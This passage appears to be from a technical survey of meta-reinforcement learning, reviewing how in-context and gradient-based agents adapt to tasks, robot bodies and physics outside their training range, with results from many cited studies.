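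Their agent needed a median of 6 trials to solve a 5×5 grid, compared with 53 for UCB-VI, an algorithm designed to explore efficiently, and 1,205 for Q-learning. On FrozenLake it needed 27, compared with 46 for UCB-VI and 1,014 for Q-learning. The hidden layouts probably helped, since both problems are grids. Zighem and Vie expect an agent trained on worlds with about 50 states to struggle in one with 500, and they leave open how well the method works when its prior is wrong.

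### Whether in-context learning can leave its training family

OmniRL's results raise the question of whether a network that handles a task it never trained on has learned something outside the range of its training, or the task was already within that range.

Supervised experiments can test this without the complication of exploration. A network receives example pairs (x, y) from a hidden function and has to predict y for a new x, with its weights frozen. The researcher chooses exactly which functions appear in training.

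In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained each transformer on one family of functions: linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks. Each transformer predicted almost perfectly on new functions from its own family. On the other families, its predictions were about as accurate as those of a function from its training family fitted to the same examples. A transformer trained on linear functions therefore fits a straight line to whatever examples it receives. If the true function is y = x² and the inputs are spread evenly around zero, the best line through the origin is flat, and more examples don't bring the prediction closer to the curve.

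Increasing the number of linear functions in training from 1,000 to 1,000,000 did not improve performance on quadratic functions or neural networks. A transformer trained on all three families did better on new kinds of function, such as cubic ones, but only about as well as the best of the three single-family transformers. It had learned to choose the family that best fitted the examples.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained a transformer on linear functions of ten inputs. Each function has ten weights, which define a point on a sphere, and training used only points within a certain angle of a fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120°, the transformer worked well only in or near the training region. Above that, it worked equally well over the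 whole sphere, including the part excluded from training.

An exact Bayesian would have stayed with the closest function inside the training region. The transformers did better outside that region because they had not fitted their prior exactly. In ten dimensions they had little to fill in, since a 120° cap leaves out only about 6% of the sphere's surface. But the threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the cap leaves out a quarter.

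Goddard and colleagues also found the trade-off seen in OmniRL's task-count experiment. Given only a few examples of a familiar function, narrowly trained transformers predicted better than ordinary least squares, the standard general method for fitting linear functions. Broadly trained transformers performed much like least squares. Both the number of training functions and how much they differed mattered. Transformers trained on too few functions memorized them, and those trained on many similar functions generalized only to others of that kind.

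Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a way to reconcile the two results. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer, trained on some linear functions that depend only on the first input and others that depend only on the second, can learn linear functions that mix the two, even if no mixture appeared in training. It cannot learn a function of a third input, and its error grows as the new function points further away from the training ones. A network can therefore learn a task that had zero probability in training, provided the task is a combination of familiar ones.

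Their rule seems too generous for full-sized transformers. Even a narrow cap on the sphere contains enough directions to build every linear function by combining them, yet Goddard and colleagues' transformers needed a very wide one. It may be possible in principle to combine familiar parts long before ordinary training produces a network that does it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, therefore advise designers to include and combine as many different tasks as they can, instead of concentrating on the one they care about.

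The supervised studies agree with OmniRL that varied training can lead a model to learn a task rather than recognize it, within a family of tasks. They give no reason to think that OmniRL generalized beyond the family it was trained on. Any small world with visible states and a fixed list of actions is a Markov decision process of the kind AnyMDP generates. CliffWalking and FrozenLake already had this form, and Pendulum roughly did once it was divided into 60 classes.

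A sharper test would be a problem like Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent observes only its position. The right move from a square depends on whether the agent has already found the key, which its observation does not show. In AnyMDP's worlds, the current state always contains everything needed to choose the best action once the rules are known, so training did not require OmniRL to track anything beyond the rules and the current state.

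## Simulated walking robots given goals outside the training range

With simulated walking robots, the distance between training and test tasks can be a single number. For example, researchers might train an agent to run at target speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second and then test it at 3. It is hard to say how far Pendulum lies from OmniRL's random training worlds, or "Spacer tool" from an ordinary XLand task.

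The robots are bodies in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged runner, and the ant has four legs. The agent observes its own body but not the target, which it has to infer from its rewards. In the speed tasks, the reward is a penalty for the difference between the robot's speed and the target speed. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, used five tests of this kind:

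| Test | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah speed, medium | 0 to 2.5 m/s | 2.5 to 3 m/s |
| Cheetah speed, hard | 0 to 1.5 m/s | 2.5 to 3 m/s |
| Ant direction | Three quarters of the circle | The remaining quarter |
| Cheetah with reversed joints | Three of the first five joints reversed | The sixth joint and two others reversed |
| Ant with reversed joints | Four of the first seven joints reversed | The eighth joint and three others reversed |

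All the test tasks lie outside the support of the training distribution.

These tests show relocated brittleness more clearly than tests on held-out tasks from within the training range. An agent may reach a held-out target of 1.2 m/s by blending familiar behaviours, as in the usual Dark Room test. The speed and direction tests move only the target outside the range and keep the body, the controls and the form of the reward the same. If an agent adapts well up to the edge of the range and badly beyond it, the likely cause is its task prior, not a short memory or an unfamiliar format.

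But higher speeds are also harder. A cheetah that starts from rest collects penalties while it accelerates, so even a specialist scores lower at 3 m/s than at 1 m/s. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures how far an agent falls short of the best return on each task, which is close to the residual gap. The direction test mostly avoids this problem because the ant's body is roughly symmetrical, so no direction should be much harder than another.

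### The argument for gradient descent

Mendonca and colleagues argue that an agent like RL² is not guaranteed to adapt to tasks outside the training range, because its whole adaptation procedure is learned. Rewards from a 3 m/s task may put the agent's memory into a state that never occurred in training, and the policy may not respond sensibly to that state.

MAML adapts by gradient descent:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ)

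Here θ is the weights, L is the loss on data from the new task, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. Training sets the starting weights but not the update rule. If the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small, the rule reduces the loss on any task, whether or not it resembles the training tasks.

Researchers call a method "consistent" if it would find the best solution to any task given unlimited data. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) point out that deep reinforcement learning does not usually meet this definition strictly. By convention, researchers still call methods like MAML consistent because gradient descent tends to work in practice.

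### Retraining on relabelled experience

MAML needs a lot of training data. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, it used 80 million steps, compared with 2.5 million for PEARL, an agent that infers the task from its history. Mendonca and colleagues designed MIER to keep the advantage of gradient descent with less training data. MIER applies gradient descent to a model of the task, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. This model is easier to update than a policy because every recorded step includes the next state and reward it should predict, whichever policy produced the step.

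MIER adapts to a new task in three stages:

1. **Identify the task.** The agent collects 200 or 400 steps of experience. A short list of numbers, the context φ, describes the task to the model, and gradient descent adjusts it to improve the model's predictions: φ′ = φ − α ∇_φ E[ −log p(s′, r | s, a; φ) ]. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the observed next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s. The policy also receives the context as an input.
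2. **Relabel old experience.** An unfamiliar task can produce a context that the policy never received in training. MIER therefore takes stored states from the training tasks, lets the current policy choose an action in each, and uses the model to fill in what would follow in the new task.
3. **Continue training.** An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy further, mostly on this synthetic experience.

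The model predicts only one step ahead from each stored state, so its errors do not build up over a long imagined run.

MIER matched the best earlier method on the medium speed test. It beat every other method on the hard speed test and the direction test, although all of them did worse as targets moved further from the training range.

Mendonca and colleagues also tested a version that stops after the first stage, which identifies the task. Adding the other two stages improved results on both speed tests and both joint tests. With the ant's joints reversed, the first stage alone did about as well as PEARL, and only the retrained policy did better. Part of the brittleness was therefore in the policy, which could not make full use of a description of the new task.

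MIER assumes that the new task has the same states and actions as the training tasks and that the designer has kept the training data. It also changes the agent's weights, so it is not in-context adaptation.

### Gradient updates in practice

Xiong and colleagues tested the consistency argument on MAML, RL² and VariBAD, a relative of RL² that infers the task with a separate network. They score an agent by

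(adapted − untrained) / (specialist − untrained)

All three terms are returns on the test task. The specialist is the same kind of agent trained on that task from scratch. A score of 1 means the residual gap has closed, and 0 means the agent is no better than an untrained network. Each method should be compared with its own specialist because the methods have different components.

The speed tests divide the range from −3 to 3 into six intervals, with negative speeds meaning running backwards. The agent trains on one interval and is tested on another. In the navigation tests, the agent moves from the centre of a circle to a goal on its edge, and the test goals lie in a different quarter of the circle from the training goals. The last column of the table shows transfer between the cheetah and the ant. "Updated" means that all the agent's weights were still trained on the new task.

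| Method | Navigation | Navigation, reward only near goal | Cheetah speed | Change of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| RL², frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RL², updated | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, updated | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

On average, the frozen agents did little or no better than untrained networks, and in navigation they did worse. In the speed test, gradient updates closed most of the gap for RL² and VariBAD as well as MAML, so the improvement did not require MAML's method of meta-training.

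In the speed test, gradient descent eventually fixed a failure that would otherwise have lasted, but it needed 2 million steps on each new task, or 10,000 trials of 200 steps, whereas the frozen agents finish adapting within a few trials.

Earlier training did not always shorten this delay. Xiong and colleagues found that the agents usually learned a new speed faster than a specialist only when that speed was closer to their training speed than to zero. For example, an agent trained at around 2.5 m/s had an advantage at 1.5 m/s, but one trained at around 0.5 m/s had none at −0.5 m/s, which required running backwards.

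MAML scored zero in the second navigation test. Its agent had trained on goals to the left and kept going left when the goal was on the right. It never received a reward, so all its gradients were zero and its weights did not change. The pessimistic bandit agent that never pulls the better arm fails for the same reason. Gradient descent can use evidence from any task, but the agent still has to collect that evidence, which the consistency argument leaves out. RL² and VariBAD did somewhat better, apparently because updates to other parts of their networks happened to disturb their behaviour and sometimes sent them in the right direction.

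Hoppmann and Scholz cite another result that complicates the argument. In a shifted cheetah-speed test, RL² scored about −150 almost from the start, while MAML did no better than −400. Raw scores like these depend partly on how well each method had learned the familiar tasks, and Xiong and colleagues designed their measure to correct for this. Even so, the scores show that a consistent method can be the worse choice in practice.

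A fully learned procedure can also extrapolate. In *Linear Representation Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Instant Adaptation*, Peng, Zhu and Jiao (2021) trained a policy network that uses the same layers for all tasks except the last layer, which differs by task. A second network, the adapter, learned to predict the last layer's weights from a single step of experience, so no gradient descent is needed at test time. This is close to in-context adaptation, since the adapter and the shared layers stay frozen.

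This agent matched or beat earlier methods on the shifted tests used by Mendonca and colleagues, except on the ant with reversed joints, where MIER did better. Peng and colleagues also report that MIER needed more than 500 seconds to adapt. When they replaced the adapter with gradient updates to the last layer, the agent reached about the same final return but needed far more experience. They therefore attribute the good extrapolation to the shared layers, since a new last layer can produce a very different policy. Their method assumes that one set of shared layers can support a good policy for every task, including unfamiliar ones.

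### Training on the hardest tasks

Instead of repairing the agent at test time, designers can change what it trains on. Lin and colleagues let an adversary choose the training tasks. Their agent learns a model *m* of the robot's physics, and for each new task it trains a policy inside that model. The objective is

min_m max_ψ [ J(π*_ψ, ψ) − J(π_{m,ψ}, ψ) ]

ψ is a list of numbers that defines the task, such as a target velocity, and J is the return in the real environment (here, the simulator). π*_ψ is the best policy for the task, and π_{m,ψ} is the policy trained inside the agent's model. The bracket is the agent's shortfall on task ψ, or how far its return falls below the best policy's. The adversary changes ψ to increase this shortfall. The agent then practises on the new task and uses the data to correct its model.

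The ant trained on target velocities between −3 and 3 along each of two axes, and the test extended the range to 5. Lin and colleagues compared the adversarial agent with agents that used the same method but drew their training tasks at random. Outside the training range, the adversarial agent's worst shortfall was much smaller, and its model predicted the ant's movements more accurately. The adversary quickly began choosing tasks at the edges of the permitted range, which random sampling seldom reaches. Training there probably gave the model more data about fast movement, which it also has to predict outside the range.

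The agent needed only 10 or 20 training tasks and 0.4 or 0.8 million steps, but it also received more information than MAML or PEARL. The method assumes that the designer can write the reward as a known formula with adjustable numbers, that the physics never changes, and that someone gives the agent the right numbers for each new task, so it doesn't have to infer the goal from experience. Lin and colleagues defend these assumptions by arguing that robustness is very hard to achieve if even the family of possible tasks is unknown.

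### A population prepared for different amounts of change

Training on a wider range of tasks can slow adaptation, as it did for OmniRL. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train several RL² agents, each for a different amount of change. Each solves

min_π max_q E_{T∼q} [ Regret(π, T) ], subject to D(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on task T and the agent's average reward. An adversary picks a task distribution q that is harder than the training distribution p, with the distance D between them at most ε. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary RL², and larger values make the agent explore more widely. At test time, Thompson sampling treats the frozen agents as arms of a bandit and learns which one does best on the new mix of tasks.

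Ajay and colleagues use a simple case to explain why rare tasks differ from tasks that never occur in training. An agent searches for a hidden goal and, after finding it, returns to it in every later trial. If the agent finds goal *g* with probability d(g) per trial, it needs 1/d(g) trials on average. The search that minimizes the average number of trials across training goals makes d(g) proportional to the square root of the goal's frequency in training. A goal that is 100 times rarer therefore takes 10 times as long to find. The agent never searches for a goal with zero frequency, so it never finds it.

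The experiments cover both kinds of out-of-distribution task. In one version of the ant task, all training targets lay within 0.5 units of the start. In the other, training targets became rarer with distance but could be any distance away. The most distant test targets, between 0.65 and 0.7 units away, had a training probability of zero in the first version and about 0.9% in the second.

Preparing agents for targets outside the training range requires tasks that the training data do not contain. A generative network learns to produce reward functions like those in training, and the adversary then pushes it to produce reward functions with targets further out. This works partly because the designers built the expected kind of change into the networks. In the network for target tasks, each reward is centred on a single location, and in the one for navigation in wind, the wind adds a constant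 push. On the target tasks, agents did worse when the tasks came from a network without this structure.

The selection took 250 adaptation periods. Ajay and colleagues gave RL², VariBAD and a third method the same number of periods to fine-tune their weights. The population matched or beat all three on every test, and its lead grew as the targets moved further away, though its own scores also fell. Fine-tuning changed the other three methods little, unsurprisingly, since their original training had used 37,500 periods.

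In the simplest navigation task, choosing an agent took 30,000 steps, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm needed more than a million. Once chosen, the agent could solve other tasks from the same mix after one trial of exploration. This saving depends on the new mix staying fixed.

The designer also has to guess how the test targets will be distributed. One variant trained each agent mainly on targets in its own ring of distances. This variant succeeded almost every time when the test targets lay in one ring, but it did no better than RL² when they were spread over the whole disc.

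### Frozen agents at higher speeds

Later in-context agents still lose performance outside the training range. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, trained a transformer called S-ICQL on recorded experience and compared it with seven rivals, all with frozen weights and a few trials per task. Target speeds ran from 0.1 to 3.0. In the ordinary test, training and test targets came from the whole range. In the shifted test, the agents trained on the lower speeds and had to reach the higher ones. The researchers split the ant's directions in the same way. Higher scores are better, including those closer to zero in the speed test:

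| Agent | Speed, ordinary | Speed, shifted | Direction, ordinary | Direction, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-ICQL | −35 | −83 | 813 | 665 |
| Distillation with Q-learning (IC-IQL) | −57 | −102 | 713 | 540 |
| Hierarchical transformer (IDT) | −59 | −103 | 632 | 520 |
| Plain distillation | −67 | −113 | 215 | 159 |
| Reward-weighted imitation (DIT) | −75 | −113 | 723 | 454 |
| Distillation with planning (DICP) | −67 | −117 | 745 | 580 |
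| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | −78 | −137 | 591 | 205 |
| Inferred task code (UNICORN) | −55 | −258 | 416 | 367 |

S-ICQL had the best score in every column. Liu and colleagues attribute its results on shifted tasks to its world model, a network that compresses recent steps into a short code from which it can predict the next state and reward. The policy receives these codes instead of the raw history. The researchers argue that the model captures regularities that hold at every speed, such as the mechanics of running, and that these carry over to new target speeds. When they plotted the codes, the tasks lay along a line in order of target speed.

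The scores give this explanation only limited support. S-ICQL lost 48 points between the two speed tests, while six of the seven other methods lost between 39 and 59. In the direction test it lost 18% of its score, about the same share as the hierarchical transformer. Much of its lead on shifted tasks was therefore already present in the ordinary test. Removing the world model lowered its score on the ordinary speed test from −35 to −56, but Liu and colleagues did not test this on the shifted tasks. Even if the world model correctly places a new speed beyond the end of the line, the policy still has to respond to a code it never received in training. Mendonca and colleagues retrained their policy because of this problem.

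The table has no specialist trained on the higher speeds, so the exact remaining gap is unknown. Some of the loss in the speed test reflects harder targets, but the drop in the direction test is harder to explain that way.

Liu and colleagues plan to use the world model to detect when a task is outside the training range, and then resume weight updates. A reliable detector would help, because Xiong and colleagues found that constantly updating the weights can temporarily lower performance on familiar tasks.

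## Vehicles and robots whose physics changes

In the speed and direction tests, the robot's body stayed the same and its goal changed. Engineers who put robots to work usually know the goal, but tyres wear, motors weaken, and the real machine never quite matches the simulator in which its controller trained. An agent can rarely observe friction or mass directly, so it has to infer them from how its body responds to its commands.

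### Why varied physics calls for memory

In robotics, domain randomization usually varies properties such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that this helps when the real system is within or near the training range, but offers no guarantee far outside it. Too much variation can also make a policy overcautious on the standard robot.

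*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) explains this caution for quadrotors, which are drones with four propellers. A policy without memory can't identify which drone model it is flying. If the drone reaches a position from which a weak model could barely recover, the policy has to break off and save it, even when the drone is agile enough to carry on.

Sometimes no single cautious policy works for every version of the physics. Let x be a cart's position relative to its target, and suppose that a push u changes x by bu, where b is 1 or −1 depending on the motor's wiring. The rule u = −kx brings the cart closer only if bk is between 0 and 2, so no single k works for both wirings. An agent with memory can identify the wiring after one push. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of systems in which no fixed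 linear rule that uses only the current state can stabilize every system, but a rule that also uses past readings can.

Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 specialist policies, each on its own simulated quadrotor, and then trained one small recurrent network to imitate all of them. The network had only 2,084 weights, and it flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The researchers had designed the training range to cover virtually every realistic quadrotor, and nine of the ten fell inside it. The tenth fell outside because it had a flexible frame. So the result mostly shows how much a well-chosen task distribution can cover.

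### OpenAI's robot hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known early example, a five-fingered robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and a recurrent network trained only in simulation had to carry them out by flipping the cube and turning its top face.

The researchers chose the training range with a method they call automatic domain randomization. It starts from a single simulated environment calibrated to the real hand. Each physical property has a lower and an upper limit, which are equal at first. The program repeatedly sets one property to one of its limits and tests the policy there. The limit moves outwards if the policy does well and inwards if it does badly.

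Akkaya and colleagues compared automatic ranges with hand-picked ones on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 times. After the same training time, the two policies did about equally well in simulation, averaging 40.5 successes with automatic ranges and 42.5 with hand-picked ones. On the real hand, the policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes and the other averaged 2.7. The simulated test didn't reveal how brittle the policy trained with hand-picked ranges was, because the test used much the same ranges. On the Rubik's Cube, the best policy completed a full scramble of 26 face turns in two of ten attempts.

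The researchers also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together and covered it with a blanket. The hand could still perform several flips and turns each time, but they did not count successes. Their simulated tests are more informative. In 10,000 trials of repeated cube flips, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. The researchers then made one of three changes after the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth:

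- **Erasing the memory.** Flips slowed down and then sped up again, although the physics had not changed. This is direct evidence that the policy was using its history.
- **Changing the physics.** Flips slowed down again, and the hand failed more often than after a memory wipe, probably because it kept making movements suited to the old physics.
- **Disabling a random joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but performance never quite reached that of a hand whose joint had been broken from the start.

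Even a hand with a joint broken from the start never matched an intact one. The broken hand may be less capable, so this shortfall should not be counted as a residual gap.

Akkaya and colleagues also trained small networks to predict physical properties from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, these networks did no better than chance at predicting whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but within seconds their accuracy exceeded 80%. For the mass of the Rubik's Cube, accuracy was only 50 to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less to a hand that turns the cube slowly. In the block task, broader training ranges raised the accuracy of size predictions from 68% to 83%. The policy seems to infer the properties that were useful in training, which leaves it unprepared when a property that didn't matter in training changes.

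### Racing 100 unfamiliar cars

A racing game lets researchers test a policy on many more vehicles than a laboratory can hold. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) trained one driving policy on about 400 cars in Gran Turismo 7 and tested it on about 100 others. They scored all of the roughly 500 cars on how unusual their features were, including mass, size, weight distribution, drive train and wheel radius, and held out the most unusual fifth for testing. The held-out cars include a tiny racing kart, an extremely fast concept car and a heavy pickup truck.

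SPARC trains two policies at once. The expert policy receives the car's true properties c, which one part of its network compresses into a code ψ(c). The second policy, the adapter, never receives the properties. It has the last 50 observations and actions, h, and learns to produce the same code from them by minimizing

L = ‖ φ(h) − ψ(c) ‖²

φ is the network that reads the history. Reinforcement learning trains the expert, and the adapter copies the rest of the expert's network. At test time only the adapter drives, and its weights are fixed, so it adapts in context. Unlike RL², which learns to adapt from reward, the adapter learns to do so by supervised learning. An older method, RMA, trains the expert first and the history network afterwards.

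The table gives the share of unfamiliar cars that finished a lap on each of three tracks, averaged over three training runs:

| Agent | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| History, trained without c | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| RMA | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Receives c at test time | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

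The agent that receives the car's true properties had the best lap times in familiar cars, but on two tracks it managed to finish in fewer unfamiliar cars than any other agent. Its network never received a kart's properties in training, so correct information about a kart may have made it drive worse. SPARC's history network trained only on ordinary cars, so it may give a strange car a code close to that of a familiar car, which the policy can use. Grooten and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that history also helps by supplying information missing from the current observation.

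SPARC's memory helped it keep difficult cars on the road but made less difference to its speed. Grooten and colleagues divide each lap time by that of the game's built-in driver and count an unfinished lap as 2, so lower scores are better. On Grand Valley, SPARC scored 1.049 and the agent without memory 1.064, but SPARC's lead came from the penalty for unfinished laps. On finished laps alone, SPARC was about 3% slower than the built-in driver and the agent without memory about 2% slower, though the second figure may exclude some of the hardest cars because the agent failed to finish with them. On the rallycross track, where both agents finished with every car, the agent without memory was slightly faster, scoring 0.956 against SPARC's 0.963.

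An update to the game provided a better test of adaptation because nobody had designed the change to suit SPARC. In March 2025 the developers changed the physics, and Grooten and colleagues ran their old agents on the new version at Grand Valley. With unfamiliar cars, the finishing rate of the agent without memory dropped from 93.2% to 74.8%, and RMA's from 95.2% to 81.6%, while SPARC's dropped only from 98.1% to 97.1%. The gap between SPARC and the agent without memory was far wider after the update than with unusual cars alone.

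### When the current state gives the physics away

An agent without memory finished with 95% of the unfamiliar cars on Grand Valley, so most of that test did not require any inference from history. The grid world with a hidden wind shows how this can happen. Smirnov and colleagues call their measure of what remains to be inferred *predictive headroom*:

headroom = E [ D_KL( T_θ(s′ | s, a) ‖ T̄(s′ | s, a) ) ]

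T_θ gives the probabilities of the next state s′ when the hidden physics θ is known. T̄ is the best prediction from the current state s and action a alone, and averages over the physics still plausible in that state. D_KL measures how much worse T̄ is than T_θ, in nats, and E averages this over the situations the agent encounters.

The two figures for the wind, 0.871 across the whole interior and 0.077 for the headroom, are in nats. At 0.871, knowing the wind multiplies the probability given to the actual next state by about 2.4 on average. At 0.077, it multiplies it by only 1.08. Counting only the places the agent visited, where different winds have more similar effects, lowers the figure from 0.871 to 0.620. The larger drop, from 0.620 to 0.077, comes from accounting for what the agent's position reveals about the wind, since some winds are more likely than others to have brought the agent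 to its current square.

Velocity can reveal hidden physics too. In another environment from Smirnov and colleagues, an unseen force pulls a moving point towards one of four corners. The headroom was 0.112 nats, and resetting the point's position every ten steps raised it only to 0.143. Resetting the velocity as well raised it to 0.473. A robot that observes its own speed may therefore have little left to infer, however widely its designers vary the physics. In a third environment, where actions sometimes fail at random, the headroom was low because the variation had little effect on the next state.

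Success under varied physics is thus evidence that an agent is robust, but not that it infers the physics. If the current state revealed the physics in training, the agent may never have learned to use its memory, and it could fail after a change that the state doesn't reveal. Low headroom doesn't prove that memory is useless, however, because small one-step errors can accumulate over a longer plan.

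Training can also make a policy more robust without teaching it to infer anything. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) changed the physics during each training trial and kept it fixed in the tests. In a car-racing game with a shifted payload, their policies received only the current state, not the payload's position. The average score over familiar and unfamiliar payloads rose from 104 when the physics stayed fixed within each training trial to 592 with the best schedule of changes. They chose that schedule from many by its test scores, so the gain is probably overstated.

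### New bodies and damaged ones

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) applied the RL² method to walking robots with different bodies. Each training task is a randomly generated robot with two or four legs, with or without wheels, and the agent keeps its memory when it falls and restarts. The memory is a Transformer-XL, as in AdA, and can reach back about 18 seconds, whereas earlier walking controllers typically used a few hundred milliseconds.

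The researchers tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on, and compared it with a specialist trained on each. The score is the average progress towards a goal, from 0 to 1:

| Agent | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Short memory, but given the body's geometry | 0.78 | 0.07 |
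| Recurrent network, same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Specialist | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The remaining gap almost closed within seconds. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, benefited most clearly from experience. It fell in its first trials but was walking stably by the fourth. The generator cannot produce some of the test robots exactly. For instance, the Berkeley Humanoid has two angled hip joints where generated robots have at most one, yet LocoFormer scored 0.99 on it after practice. These robots were outside the training distribution only in such details, because the generator follows common design principles.

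Damage made the robots' bodies even less like those in training. The generator makes no three-legged robots, but when the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot as it walked, the robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after 2 to 3 seconds. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 or 8 seconds and then began to walk with large swings of its thighs. A robot on stilts steadied itself after a few steps, and one with locked wheels switched from rolling to walking.

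These are video demonstrations, without success rates or comparisons with specialists trained on the damaged bodies. They show that the agent can adapt to such changes, but not how often it does or how well a damaged robot could walk at best. LocoFormer's breadth also required 500 times as much computation as a single specialist, and people had to design the generator by hand.

The main alternative to having the policy discover the robot's body by trial and error is to give it a description. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) feeds the network the masses, joints and links listed in a robot's design file, along with a summary of recent motion. One policy controlled two real robots, each set up to walk on two, three or four legs. The file has to be correct, however, and it does not update when a joint seizes.

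### A robot arm with a record of its actions

The same idea can help vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot movements. Most of these models use only the current images, which may not show that a camera has moved or that the arm overshoots its commands. *Reflective VLA* (Lian, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the model a record of its last seven stored interactions. Each interaction consists of what the robot observed, the ten-step movement it made and what it observed afterwards.

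The model learned by imitating demonstrations, with no rewards at any stage. It is therefore not meta-RL, although it does adapt in context.

Lian and colleagues compared it with a model that had the same design and training data but no record. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test with seven kinds of change, average success rose from 82.3% to 87.7%:

| What changed | No record | With record |
|---|---|---|
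| Robot | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Background | 85.8% | 92.7% |
| Camera | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| Image noise | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Lighting | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| Layout of objects | 75.0% | 73.0% |

Success improved in five of the seven categories, though the gain for lighting was negligible. The largest gain, 22.9 points, was for changes to the robot's configuration, and it accounts for more than half of the rise in the average. A new wording or layout doesn't alter how the robot's movements affect what it sees, so a record of those effects helps little in those cases.

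A separate experiment tested which part of the record mattered under three changes: the ordinary camera shift, a harder one that moves every camera, and a constant error between the commanded and the actual movement. Average success was 73.1% with no record, 72.3% with past observations only, 73.8% with observations and actions, and 77.8% when the record also contained the observation after each action. The agent needed to connect its actions with their effects, so a longer memory was not enough by itself.

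The constant movement error is the cleanest test of inference, because no single image reveals it. The success rate with this error rose from 55.2% to 61.3%, so the robot still failed in almost four in ten attempts. Lian and colleagues do not report results for a specialist trained with the error, but a success rate this low suggests that the record removed only part of the brittleness.

The gains were larger on a real arm. Demonstrations were recorded from ten camera positions, and the tests used five of these and five new ones. With the new positions, success at placing an object in a box rose from 32% to 76%, and in a smaller bowl from 16% to 64%. The model with the record reached 92% and 72% with familiar positions, so it had closed most of the gap between new and familiar positions. The new positions came from the same areas to the left, front and right of the table as the training ones,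 so this was a test of interpolating between familiar views.

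## Agents whose recent history is stale or misleading

Lian and colleagues' robot arm benefited from a record of its recent movements because the record was accurate and up to date. An adaptive agent can fail at a task it would otherwise handle well if its history is outdated, false or unlike the histories in its training. A policy with fixed weights and no memory does not have this weakness. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) point out in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* that such a policy ignores the rewards it receives at test time, so tampering with them cannot mislead it.

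### When the task changes partway

RL² training samples a task and keeps it fixed for the whole adaptation period. Everything in the agent's memory then comes from the current task, so training does not reward discarding old evidence.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* defines a piece of history as valid if the agent makes better decisions with it than without it. Old evidence becomes useful again if an earlier task returns, and a recent success can mislead the agent if the rewards have just changed.

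A two-armed bandit shows how long stale evidence can mislead an agent. One arm gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%. The agent knows these probabilities but not which arm is which. Each success multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the better one by four, and each failure divides them by four. After 50 pulls, about 40 results point to the right arm and 10 to the wrong one, a lead of 30. If the arms then swap, each pull reduces the lead by 0.6 on average, so the agent needs about 50 more pulls before it switches arms. If the swap came after 500 pulls, the agent would need about 500 more.

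An agent that expects a 1% chance of a swap at every pull never becomes so certain. Its odds stay below about 74 to 1, and three failures in a row are enough to make it try the other arm. The table gives the approximate average loss over the 200 pulls that follow the first 50:

| Agent | Arms stay the same | Arms swap after pull 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy that always pulls the first arm, which starts as the better one | 0 | 120 |
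| Adds up all its evidence | 0 | 30 |
| Allows for a 1% chance of a swap at each pull | 2 | 5 |

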